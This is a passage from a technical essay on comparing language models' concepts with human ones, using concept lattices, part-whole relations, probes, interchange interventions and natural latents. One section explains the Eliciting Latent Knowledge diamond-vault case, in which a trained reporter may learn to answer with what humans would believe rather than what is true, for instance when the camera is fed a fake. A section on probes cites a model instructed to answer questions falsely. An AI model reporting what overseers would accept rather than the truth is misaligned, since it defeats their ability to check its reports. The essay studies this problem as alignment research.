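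In *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis*, Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT and Claude suggest names for concepts from a small dataset about pizzerias, varying the information the models received. One concept, CPizzer35, covers pizzerias that serve at least one pizza with pesto and only vegan summer ingredients. When the models saw only this concept, they chose "Vegan Pesto Pizzeria" in all four trials. When they named all the concepts together, eight trials produced six different names for it, including "Pesto Pizza Pizzeria" and "Pesto Summer Pizzeria".

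Even the unanimous name is misleading because it suggests that the restaurant is vegan, when it might serve just one vegan pizza. Gutierrez and colleagues also warn that a bad name can lead to more bad names if other concepts' names build on it.

Naming is hardest for concepts that have no attribute or object of their own, because their names have to come from neighboring concepts. But it can be difficult even in the table with the egg-laying bat, where the model's most general concept contains all four animals and has the intent {eggs}. The extent suggests the name "animal", while the intent suggests "egg-layer". People have both concepts, and the model's concept has the extent of the first and the intent of the second.

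For this reason, a comparison should match extents and intents first and use names only to report the results. A simple test of a name is whether people who haven't seen the concept can use the name to pick out its members. "Vegan Pesto Pizzeria" would fail, because many people would probably leave out a member that also sells ham pizza.

### Disagreement between people

When people disagree, no model can agree perfectly with all of them. For example, Wille's study of reasons for price differences showed that children and young adults can have different tables.

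Suppose a second person has seen a bat paddle ashore after falling into a pond, and therefore marks the bat as a swimmer. Otherwise, this person's table is the same as the original human one. Here is how the second person and the model compare with the first person:

| Measure | Model: bats lay eggs | Second person: bats swim |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that agree | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Shared extents | 7 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
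| Shared concepts | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Rules that differ | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Conceptual distance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Domenach's dissimilarity | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Shared extents and Domenach's measure both put the model closer to the first person than the second person is. Only the number of shared concepts puts the second person closer. Yet most people would consider it debatable whether bats swim, but plainly wrong to say that they lay eggs.

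We need several people's answers for each cell to distinguish a model's departure from human consensus from ordinary disagreement among people. If a share p of people mark a cross, two people chosen at random disagree about that cell with probability 2p(1 − p). If 60% say that bats swim, two people disagree 48% of the time, and a model that says they do disagrees with a random person 40% of the time. If nobody says that bats lay eggs, people never disagree about that cell, but a model that says they do disagrees with everyone. Averaging over all the cells would hide this difference, so a comparison should report separately on the cells where people are nearly unanimous.

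The example also shows that a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, just by matching the majority. The average level of human agreement is therefore a fairly low standard, but the comparisons of language models described so far don't include even this baseline. Xiong's reference answers, for instance, came from GPT-4o.

Combining people's answers into one majority table can break rules that each person's answers satisfy. Suppose three people judge an unfamiliar animal. The first says it flies, lays eggs and has feathers, the second says only that it flies, and the third says only that it lays eggs. Each of these rows satisfies flies + eggs → feathers. But two people say it flies, two say it lays eggs, and only one says it has feathers, so the majority row breaks the rule. A model that had learned the rule correctly would then appear wrong when compared with the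 majority table.

It is safer to compare the model with each person separately, or to look for what people have in common. *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (Felde and Stumme, 2022) extends attribute exploration to groups whose members contradict one another, to find the views they share. A model could be compared with those shared views first, since differences of opinion among the experts can't explain a disagreement there.

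## Part-whole relations

A concept lattice orders concepts by is-a links, so it can place "sparrow" under "bird" but not "wheel" under "bicycle". A wheel isn't a kind of bicycle, since it has no pedals or saddle.

To represent parts properly, we need links between objects and to know what "part" means. If we only added a column called "has a wheel" to the table and gave the bicycle and the car a cross in it, nothing in the table would connect this column to wheels themselves, so we couldn't use the fact that wheels are round to learn anything about bicycles.

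### The theory of parts

**Mereology** is the formal theory of parts and wholes. The logician Stanisław Leśniewski developed an early version, and the subject became central to metaphysics after Henry Leonard and Nelson Goodman published *The Calculus of Individuals* in 1940, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Pxy means "x is part of y", the core axioms are:

- **Reflexivity:** Pxx. Everything is part of itself.
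- **Transitivity:** if Pxy and Pyz, then Pxz. If a feather is part of a wing and the wing is part of a bird, the feather is part of the bird.
- **Antisymmetry:** if Pxy and Pyx, then x = y. Two different things can't be parts of each other.

Reflexivity is mostly a convenience. A **proper part** is any part other than the whole itself, which is closer to what people usually mean.

These axioms can't distinguish parts from kinds, because the order of every concept lattice obeys all three. A further principle, **weak supplementation**, does better. It requires that if x is a proper part of y, then y has another part that doesn't overlap x. If we take a wheel off a bicycle, for example, something must be left over. The is-a order can break this principle. In the lattice of four animals, the only nonempty concept below "flier" is "sparrow", so there is nothing to serve as the second part.

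### Six kinds of part

English speakers use "part of" for several different relations. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, distinguish six, using three properties:

| Kind | Example | Position or timing matters to its function | Similar to the whole | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | handle of a cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member of a collection | tree in a forest | no | no | yes |
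| Portion of a mass | slice of pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel in a bike | no | no | no |
| Feature of an activity | paying when shopping | yes | no | no |
| Place in an area | oasis in a desert | no | yes | no |

Membership in a collection is easy to confuse with the is-a relation. Winston and colleagues point out that things belong to a class because they are similar, but to a collection because they are close together or socially connected. So even if the extent of the concept "tree" contains every tree in a table, those trees need not form a forest.

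Transitivity seems to fail when an argument mixes these kinds. LibreTexts' *Part Whole Relations* gives the example of a musician's hand, which is part of the musician, who is part of an orchestra, though the hand isn't part of the orchestra. Winston and colleagues explain such cases as equivocation. The hand is a component of the musician, while the musician is a member of the orchestra, so "part of" changes meaning between the two premises. In their view, transitivity holds as long as the meaning stays the same.

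The linguist D. A. Cruse argued that fingers are part of the hand but not of the arm, because the hand is only attached to the arm. Finger to hand and hand to arm both look like relations between a component and an object, so the six kinds of part-whole relation don't explain this case.

The number of kinds of part-whole relations isn't settled either. In Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston's *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations* (1988), people sorted examples into groups, which yielded three major types. A comparison between people and a model doesn't need a final list, but it should record different kinds of links separately. Otherwise, a model could appear to violate transitivity just because it correctly denies that a musician's hand is part of an orchestra.

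### Relational concept analysis

Relational concept analysis extends concept lattices to objects that are linked to one another. Rouane-Hacene, Huchard and colleagues (2013), in *Relational Concept Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. Make one table for each kind of object, and compute its lattice.
2. Make a separate table of links between the objects.
3. For each concept among the linked objects, add a column such as "has some part that belongs to this concept".
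4. Compute the lattices again, and repeat until no new concepts appear.

Take three vehicles and three parts. The vehicle table has a column for traveling on land, with crosses for the bicycle and the car, and a column for traveling on water, with a cross for the boat. Its lattice has four concepts: all vehicles, land vehicles, the boat and the empty concept. In the parts table, the wheel is round, the engine burns fuel and the hull is watertight. The links are:

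| has part | wheel | engine | hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | × | | |
| car | × | × | |
| boat | | × | × |

The parts lattice has a concept for each part, one for all parts and an empty one. These give the vehicle table five new columns. No vehicle has a part in the empty concept, and the other four columns are:

| | some part | some round part | some part that burns fuel | some watertight part |
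|---|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | × | × | | |
| car | × | × | × | |
| boat | × | | × | × |

The vehicle lattice now has six concepts. One of the two new concepts contains the car and the boat, which both have a part that burns fuel. People would call them motor vehicles. The other contains only the car, the only land vehicle with such a part.

The new columns refer to concepts rather than to particular parts, so two vehicles can share a column without sharing a part. A steamroller has a drum instead of a front wheel, but both count as round parts. *Convergence issues in Relational Concept Analysis based on AOC-posets* (Dolques, Braud and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ancient remedies and the plants they contain. Two remedies have identical rows in the original table because both come as pills and potions. The links to plants separate them because only one contains a plant with useful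 flowers (garlic).

Repeating the process matters when links form chains. Suppose a third table lists three companies, one that rents out bicycles, one cars and one boats. In the first round, the program can group the companies only by the original vehicle concepts, such as land vehicles. That round also adds the concept of motor vehicles to the vehicle lattice, so in the second round the program can put the car and boat companies in a group of their own. A third round adds nothing, so the program stops.

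The procedure always ends. Adding columns to a table never removes an extent, because the old columns still apply to the same objects. The lattices can therefore only grow, and they must eventually stop growing because a finite set of objects has a finite number of subsets. If the links don't form cycles, a single pass is enough, starting with the parts and ending with the companies.

The lattices can become very large because each concept in one lattice adds a column to another table. To save work, we can keep only the concepts that carry an object or attribute label in the diagram, which never outnumber the rows and columns combined. But Dolques and colleagues show that this shortcut can prevent the program from stopping when links form cycles. New columns can move a label off a concept, which removes the concept and the columns that refer to it, and the concept can then return in a later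 round. Their repaired version never deletes a column.

### Changing one link

Now suppose a model agrees with people about both tables and every link, except that it doesn't link the boat to the engine. Only the car then has a part that burns fuel, so the concept containing the car and the boat disappears. The other five extents remain. The ordinary lattices of vehicles and parts are still identical to the human ones, so a comparison that ignored the links would show perfect agreement.

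Errors in the parts table can also change the vehicle lattice. If the model's links were all correct but its parts table listed wheels as burning fuel, every vehicle would have a part that burns fuel. The concept of motor vehicles would disappear again, and so would the concept containing only the car. It therefore makes sense to compare the parts first, then the links, then the wholes.

The missing link might not be a mistake, because sailing boats often have no engine. Winston and colleagues discuss a similar optional part, the refrigerator in a kitchen. A row for "motorboat", or for a particular boat in a photograph, would avoid the ambiguity.

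### Links that form circles

Relations such as "is bonded to" create cycles, because if one atom is bonded to another, the second is also bonded to the first. *Stepwise functional refoundation of relational concept analysis* (Euzenat, 2023) shows that when relations form cycles, more than one family of lattices can fit the data.

For example, a table might list four atoms with no attributes. Atoms a and b are bonded to each other, and so are c and d. The program starts with a single concept that contains all four. Each atom is bonded to some atom in this concept, so the new column has a cross in every row and the program stops.

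But a lattice with separate concepts for {a, b} and {c, d} would also be consistent. Atoms a and b are exactly the atoms bonded to something in {a, b}, so the column built from that concept produces the same concept again. Euzenat proves that relational concept analysis always returns the smallest acceptable family of lattices and describes a way to compute the largest. For a comparison, we should choose the same kind of family for people and the model. Otherwise, their lattices could differ even if their tables and links were identical.

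### Deriving rules about parts

We can also compare rules instead of lattices. Description logics are formal languages for writing ontologies, and their axioms can mention links. For example:

car ⊑ ∃hasPart.wheel

This means that every car has some part that is a wheel. The symbol ⊑ stands for is-a, and ∃ means "some".

Kriegel's *Efficient Axiomatization of OWL 2 EL Ontologies from Data* describes a program that derives such axioms from a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are links. The program first merges objects that satisfy exactly the same descriptions in the language. Then it builds a table whose columns include simple attributes and descriptions such as "has some part that is round". It computes the canonical basis of this table and rewrites each implication as an axiom. Every axiom of this kind that is true of the data follows from the resulting list.

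In the vehicle example, the model without the link between boat and engine satisfies an axiom that the human data doesn't:

∃hasPart.burnsFuel ⊑ travelsOnLand

An axiom such as "everything with a part that burns fuel travels on land" is easier to discuss than a missing concept. Kriegel's axioms spell out their descriptions in full, whereas the columns in relational concept analysis refer to other concepts in the lattices.

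Kriegel also shows how to derive axioms about the links themselves. One possible axiom is transitivity, which means that a part of a part is also a part of the whole. A program could therefore check whether transitivity holds in a model's links instead of assuming it, although Kriegel's prototype doesn't include this step.

Computing a complete list of axioms takes exponential time in the worst case. Kriegel tested the prototype on 614 datasets with up to 747,998 objects, allowing eight hours and 80 GB of memory on a twelve-year-old server. The prototype succeeded on every dataset with at most 100 objects after merging. Between 1,000 and 10,000 objects, it failed unless Kriegel limited the length and depth of the descriptions, and with these limits it succeeded on most datasets. Above 10,000 objects, it succeeded only sometimes, even with very strict limits. Newer hardware would help, but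 limiting the descriptions means that some axioms could be missing.

### Counting to four

The diamond maximizer's goal is defined by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, which the quantifier "some" can't express. In graphite, a carbon atom is typically bonded to three others. Atoms in both materials are bonded to some carbon and only to carbon, so relational concept analysis can't separate diamond from graphite without counting bonds, unless the atoms have other distinguishing attributes.

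Bonding between a diamond's atoms isn't a part-whole relation, since neither atom is part of the other. The data therefore needs one set of links from the diamond to its atoms and another between bonded atoms.

Relational concept analysis has versions of step 3 that count. If r(g) is the set of objects linked to g, and C is a concept's extent, Euzenat lists this condition for "at least n links into C":

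|r(g) ∩ C| ≥ n

The 2013 paper by Rouane-Hacene and colleagues has a stricter condition, which also requires every linked object to belong to C. A car with four wheels and an engine satisfies Euzenat's condition for "at least four wheels" but not the stricter one, because the engine isn't a wheel. For carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors, the two conditions normally give the same result, because a carbon atom usually has no more than four neighbors.

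Kriegel's description logic can't express counts. Writing "bonded to some carbon" four times means the same as writing it once, because all four statements can refer to the same atom. Richer description logics can express counts. Kriegel notes that the theory extends to more expressive logics, but it isn't clear whether the computation would be practical. The two that Kriegel suggests as promising, ELI and Horn-ALC, don't include counting.

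| Formalism | "has a part that is a wheel" | "bonded to at least four carbon atoms" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept lattice | only if someone supplies the column | only if someone supplies the column |
| Relational concept analysis with "some" and "only" | yes | no |
| Relational concept analysis with counting | yes | yes |
| Kriegel's description logic | yes | no |
| First-order logic, the usual language of mereology | yes | yes |

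Counting also requires a separate row for each atom. In the vehicle example, the car has one link to "wheel", so a program would count one wheel. A model's embedding of the word "carbon" has the same limitation because it represents carbon in general rather than five particular atoms.

### What language models know about parts

In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) tested GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 7B on part-whole pairs such as wheel and car. Some pairs came from a study in which 725 people listed properties of everyday things, and others came from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge.

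In one test, models were asked whether one thing is part of another, such as whether a wheel is part of a car. A model that answered correctly was then asked the reverse, whether the car is part of the wheel, and passed only if it got both right. On the ConceptNet pairs, GPT-4 passed 69% of the time with questions and 66% with true-or-false statements. The Llama models did much worse.

The models were better at listing parts than at judging them. Proietti and Lenci found that 97.5% of a sample of GPT-4's parts were correct. But when they turned GPT-4's own list of 11,627 parts into questions, it passed the two-way test only 81% of the time. One possible reason is that it tends to agree. A model that always said yes would get every original question right but every reversed one wrong.

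Sentence probabilities avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to answer a question. Proietti and Lenci compared the probability of "The wheel is a part of the car" with that of the reversed sentence. Both Llama models gave the correct sentence a higher probability about 75% of the time. For random pairs of objects, each order had the higher probability about equally often.

These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models capture part-whole relations. The tests also cover only the models' answers and predictions, not their internal representations.

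### Looking for parts in a model's vectors

Proietti and Lenci also looked for a "part of" direction in the Llama models. They used the vectors that represent words at the models' input and output, not the activations in between. For each pair, they subtracted the whole's vector from the part's vector. They averaged these differences over the other pairs to get a direction d, and then computed:

(v_part − v_whole) · d

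If the models encoded the relation as a single direction, this number would be clearly positive for almost every pair. It was positive for 69–73% of the pairs from people and ConceptNet, and only 10–14% of those pairs scored higher than every random pair. Proietti and Lenci conclude that the relation is only partly linear.

Even a perfect result would not have shown which things are parts of which, because the formula scores each word separately. It equals v_part · d − v_whole · d, so if "car" and "sparrow" had the same score, it would rate a wheel as equally likely to be part of either. Shuffling the wholes among the pairs would leave both the average difference and the average score along any fixed direction unchanged. The method can therefore test whether words for parts differ from words for wholes, but it can't fill in a table linking parts to their wholes.

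Proietti and Lenci got stronger results when they computed separate directions for vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds. Average scores ranged from 32 to 44 for pairs from the same group and from −2 to 9 for pairs from other groups. They interpret this as evidence that the models represent "part of a bird" and "part of a vehicle" separately, rather than as one general part-whole relation.

A simpler explanation is that the vectors for the wholes are similar. Subtracting "robin" from "beak" and "sparrow" from "feather" subtracts whatever the bird vectors have in common both times, so unrelated words paired with the same birds could produce a similar direction. Proietti and Lenci acknowledge that similarities between the wholes seem to explain most of the result. Pairing the birds with words that aren't parts of birds would be a useful control.

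Apparently nobody has built a relational lattice from a model's internals. Dolques and colleagues survey applications of these lattices to software design, river monitoring, pediatric cancer and other subjects, but none to the internals of a neural network. Language models appear in their survey only as tools for interpreting results.

Attribute directions or SAE features could supply the tables of wholes and parts, provided the model represents both. The links between them are harder to get because they require a score that depends on the part and the whole together, such as v_part · W v_whole, where W is a matrix fitted to known pairs. For Llama 2 7B, W would have about 16.8 million entries, while Proietti and Lenci had 1,742 pairs from people and ConceptNet. W could easily memorize the pairs, so a fair test would need new wholes, as well as false pairs, such as a wheel and a sparrow, made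 by shuffling true ones.

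## What a matching lattice would establish

Even if a model's lattice matches the human one by every measure, from individual crosses to part-whole links, the inference that the model has our concepts can fail in several ways.

### Which attribute is flying

The earlier table in which the bat lays eggs stays the same if we swap "flies" with "swims", the sparrow with the penguin, and the bat with the salmon. The sparrow's row becomes the penguin's, and the bat's becomes the salmon's. If the rows and columns had no names, nothing in the lattice would show which column stands for flying.

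The original human table doesn't have this symmetry, because the bat is the only animal in it that doesn't lay eggs. Once we find the bat, its one attribute must be flying, and the other names follow. But this works only if we already know that the table is about these animals. Here is a table about something else:

| | red | green | fruit | edible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | × | | × | × |
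| lime | | × | × | × |
| brick | × | | | |
| lettuce | | × | | × |

The crosses are in the same cells as in the human table of animals, so the two lattices have the same shape. A larger table would be less likely to match an unrelated one by chance, but its shape still wouldn't determine whether it was about birds or fruit.

The best reply is that a comparison doesn't have to rely on shape, because people and the model can be shown the same labeled pictures. In the symmetric table, a single label is enough to identify a feature. If the model's unnamed feature is active for the sparrow, it matches "flies" and not "swims".

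However, labels rule out only alternatives that differ on the labeled objects. The attribute "weighs less than 100 grams" could also apply to the sparrow and the bat but not to the penguin and the salmon. If six more animals are unlabeled, 64 different attributes fit the four labeled ones equally well.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in interpretability generally, evidence picks out a class of interpretations that the tests so far can't tell apart. The paper compares them to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. More tests make the class smaller. The remaining ambiguity matters in practice only if the interpretations left differ in a case that people care about.

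### Cases that nobody has labeled

We can use statistics to estimate how often people and a model would disagree about new objects of a familiar kind. If they agree on 1,000 cells drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of all such cells. This bound doesn't apply to objects unlike any in the sample.

There is an argument that no automatic method could safely extend a human concept to every new case. Suppose a method learns from people's answers to easy questions, such as whether a diamond is in a vault when anyone can see that it is. It may wrongly answer "no" but must never wrongly answer "yes". It must also answer "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones.

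Since every "yes" is correct, we can add the new cases to the easy ones and run the method again, using a different model if necessary. If we can always find a model whose internal computations help with some remaining case, the process can stop only when the method answers every case correctly. The steps might shrink and never reach that point. But if they did reach it, a finite list of easy answers would have determined what "in the vault" means in situations that nobody had imagined.

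A matching lattice seems unlikely to show that a model would extend concepts to new cases as people do, because how people extend a concept depends partly on what they value. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, all the organs would work, but the dog would starve because it couldn't live on any food on Earth. Most owners would not call this dog healthy. Mirroring a diamond changes nothing that people care about, and rotating the dog or the diamond is harmless. A list of answers about ordinary dogs and diamonds doesn't include which of these changes matter to people.

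A method could answer "unclear" for strange cases, and a system that makes plans could choose only futures in which the diamond is plainly in the vault. But the method would have to recognize which cases are strange, and mirroring looks about as harmless as rotation to anyone who doesn't know what dogs need.

A second reply is to question the assumption that a helpful model always exists. We have little reason to believe it if the question has no settled answer in some of the remaining cases. This reply seems strong enough to block the general conclusion, but it doesn't make the mirrored dog any easier to detect.

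A lattice can sometimes show that an object lies outside what the comparison covered. The dolphin, for example, breaks the rule swims → eggs. But in a table with columns for fur, barking and four legs, the mirrored dog has the same row as any other dog. A column for "can live on ordinary food" would separate them, but someone would have to think of it and consider it important. People's values therefore affect the comparison through their choice of columns.

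### Readable but unused

Levine's caution about attribute directions applies even to the objects in the table: the model may not use a concept that researchers can read from its activations. One way to check is an **interchange intervention**. Researchers run the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copy one component of the source's activations into the base:

Δa = (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

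Here a_base and a_source are the two activation vectors, v is a direction of length 1, and Δa is the change to a_base. If the model uses v to represent flying, copying the component along v from the sparrow's activation into the penguin's should make the model predict text about a penguin that flies. Its predictions about feathers should stay the same.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested directions for birth year in Llama 2 7B. They gave the model 8,000 names of people born between 1900 and 1999, each followed by "was born in 19", and used its probabilities for the next digit to calculate an expected decade. They found directions in three ways:

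- **Least squares** picks the direction that best predicts the birth year from the activations.
- **Ridge regression** does the same but penalizes large weights. They tried many penalties and kept the one that worked best under intervention.
- **Distributed alignment search** ignores readability and looks for the direction whose interchange best moves the output toward the source person's decade.

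| Direction | Error when reading the year | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

An error of 1 in the middle column would mean the direction was no help in predicting the year. Least squares predicted the year best, but intervening along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The direction that gave the most control over the year was the worst at predicting it.

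The explanation is in the formula for the weights. After splitting the activation space into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is:

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. If the model uses a direction with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with birth year (scaled to have variance 1), least squares gives that direction a weight of 0.5. If an unused direction has variance 0.0001, chance typically produces a covariance of about 0.00011 with 8,000 names, which gives a weight of 1.1, more than twice that of the used direction. With the penalty that worked best, λ/n is 1.25, and the weights become 0.22 for the used direction and 0.00009 for the unused one.

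Testing on new examples doesn't always expose the problem. It did for Llama, where least squares did worse than ridge regression in a separate test on names left out of the fitting. But Emneby and colleagues also studied a tiny network trained on sequences of symbols. In that network, least squares was about ten times as accurate as ridge regression on new sequences, yet interventions along the least-squares directions had almost no effect.

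This result matters for Xiong's attribute directions because, when the groups with and without the attribute are the same size, Xiong's formula gives the same direction as ridge regression on yes-or-no labels. Researchers who use the formula should therefore use interventions to choose λ, rather than choosing it only to keep the calculation stable.

SAE features have a similar problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe (a probe is a simple classifier that reads something from activations) in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

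Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The gap between the first two groups was smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues hadn't used for the rankings, at 12% against 8.5%. So the probe-only features had some effect on the answers, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features the model used.

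Researchers could respond to this objection by running the interventions, and they could test rules the same way. If a model uses the rule feathers → eggs, giving feathers to an unfamiliar animal should make the model more likely to predict that it lays eggs. If the prediction doesn't change, the rule may just describe the animals in the table. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a successful intervention shows that a change at one place affects the output under the conditions tested, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms for the same job.

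### What is true and what people would say

A model's concept could match the human one on every labeled case and still be the wrong concept. The best-known example is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. In it, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. People want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

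Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and expresses it in human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer.

In terms of a table, the two reporters correspond to two columns:

| | diamond is there | people would say it is there |
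|---|---|---|
| nobody enters the vault | × | × |
| a robber takes the diamond in plain view | | |
| a robber takes it and hangs a crooked photo over the camera | | |
| a robber takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | | × |

People can label the first three rows correctly, and the columns are identical there, so both reporters get the same score in training. The reporters differ only on the last row, which people would label wrongly. If such mistakes get into the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it makes the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in this training setup rules out the human simulator, not that training would produce it.

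Checking is-a links doesn't distinguish a model that represents what is there from one that represents what people would say is there. If people would say that a diamond is there, they would also say that a mineral is there. If we put "people would say that" in front of every column label in the human table, every cross, concept and rule would stay the same, as long as people judge the objects correctly.

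The best reply is to create cases where the experimenters know more than the people who supply the labels. The experimenters could remove the diamond, play a fake video and record the true answer. The two columns would then differ for any trick that people can stage, but not for one too complicated for people to understand. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data and argue that none of them solves the problem.

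Researchers could also look for two features that match a human attribute equally well on labeled cases but disagree on unlabeled ones. Even without knowing which feature was right, they would know not to trust the match on the cases where the two disagree.

### When the model has different units

So far, people and the model have had tables with the same rows. Christiano and colleagues give an example where this fails. A person might keep track of where the diamond is, with answers such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead keep track of what is at each position in space. A person's table would have a row for the diamond, while the predictor's would have rows for positions. The tables would share no rows, so we couldn't compare the extents of their concepts.

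In this example, a simple translation finds the position that contains the diamond and checks which of the person's answers covers it. We could then use whole scenes as rows in both tables, with a column for "the diamond is in the vault". But the translation contains the human concept of a vault, so somebody has to supply the translation or learn it from labeled scenes. With 1,000 positions and three possible answers, there are 3^1000 ways to assign answers to positions, and labeled scenes determine the answers only for positions where a diamond has been.

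Too much freedom in the translation also makes a match meaningless. If the model is never in exactly the same internal state for two different scenes, some function converts its states into the human rows without error, whatever the model has learned. The same is true of the camera's raw pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly warns that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, even if the information isn't there.

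A fair comparison would allow only simple translations and test them on new scenes. The shuffled-label control suggested earlier for Xiong's directions would also help. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version for probes that assigns random labels to words.

### Natural latents

Two mathematical theories address this problem more directly, because they don't require the two sides to have the same objects. They start from shared observations and describe when one side's internal variables must be recoverable from the other's.

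The first is the theory of natural latents, the source of Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee described at the start. They call an agent's internal variable, or latent, Λ **natural** if it meets the guarantee's two conditions. Mediation requires that Λ account for everything two observations X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy requires that each observation alone determine Λ. For two patches of a bicycle photograph, the bicycle's color meets redundancy if both patches show it, and mediation only if the patches have nothing else in common.

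Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, using some other latent that meets the mediation condition. That latent must account for everything the two observations share. Since each observation alone determines Λ, the information about Λ is shared, so the second agent's latent must determine Λ too. The redundancy condition is also necessary for this guarantee. The second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ accounts for everything it shares with X₂. That latent determines Λ only if X₁ alone determines Λ, and the same argument applies to X₂.

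The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Suppose one agent tracks only whether most flips in a batch are heads, and another tracks the exact bias. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so the theorem guarantees that the second agent's latent approximately determines the first agent's. On average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

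This guarantee is stronger than any in formal concept analysis, but it applies only where natural latents exist. Labels are also still needed. The theorem guarantees that some function connects two latents, so if one is a temperature in Celsius, the other could be in Fahrenheit or any other code. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

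### Condensation

The second theory, condensation, comes from a 2025 paper by Sam Eisenstat and covers descriptions with many latents instead of one. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

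*Elementary condensation*, a 2026 blog post, gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals ("cat" or "dog") or tools ("hammer" or "saw"), and then three words are each drawn from that topic. If each word has its own notebook, each notebook holds 2 bits, so a question about the first two words requires 4 bits. But those two words contain only 3 bits of information between them, because they share a topic. A better system has one notebook for the topic, tagged with all three words, and a 1-bit notebook for each word. It needs exactly 3 bits for this question and is equally efficient for every other question.

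When the clerk never fetches more than the minimum, Eisenstat calls the system a perfect condensation. Any two perfect condensations of the same data agree in that each notebook, together with all the broader ones above it, determines its counterpart in the other system. For example, one system might write 0 for "cat" and "hammer", while another writes 0 for "cat" and "saw". Their notebooks for the first word don't determine each other alone, but they do once we add the topic. According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result.

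A perfect condensation requires every word to reveal the topic by itself. If both topics included the word "bat", one for the animal and the other for the baseball bat, no perfect condensation would exist. Eisenstat's theorem also covers imperfect systems, but the correspondence can be looser. In *Research directions in condensation*, he considers two summaries of a random walk, each recording its position at selected times. If the selected times differ, the variables don't match one to one, but a few variables in one summary nearly determine each variable in the other. He also wants less artificial examples.

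Neither theory provides a general procedure for finding the latents inside a neural network. *Elementary condensation* calculates the efficiency score for features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. On the openings of children's stories, SAE features scored better than the main directions of variation, which scored better than random directions. On a task with repeated words, the main directions scored better than the SAE features. The post doesn't test whether two good systems find the same concepts. One way to test this would be to train two SAEs from different random starting points and compare their features.

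| | Concept lattices | Natural latents | Condensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | a table of crosses for each side, with the same objects or a map between them | the same predictions about some observations, and a latent that each observation determines | the same data, and an efficient set of latents on each side |
| Guarantees | that each table has a lattice, but not that the lattices agree | that one latent is recoverable from the other | that groups of latents are recoverable from each other |
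| Leaves out | probabilities, and anything not in the table | cases without a natural latent | the cost of computation |

All three also leave open whether the model uses what it represents. Even when a theorem guarantees that a function connects two latents, the function may be too complicated to find. Concept lattices have the practical advantage that researchers can compute them from whatever table they have and see exactly which objects and attributes differ.

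### What a mismatch shows

A mismatch also has at least three possible explanations. If a model's table has a cross marking bats as egg-laying, the probe may have misread the model, the model may falsely believe that bats lay eggs, or the model's concept may not be egg-laying.

Researchers can check for a misreading by asking the model whether bats lay eggs and by intervening on the direction. If the model answers correctly and the intervention has no effect, the probe is probably at fault. If the model also answers that bats lay eggs and bats are the only error, this suggests a false belief. If the model has a cross for every animal that roosts or builds a nest, whether or not it lays eggs, it probably has a different concept.

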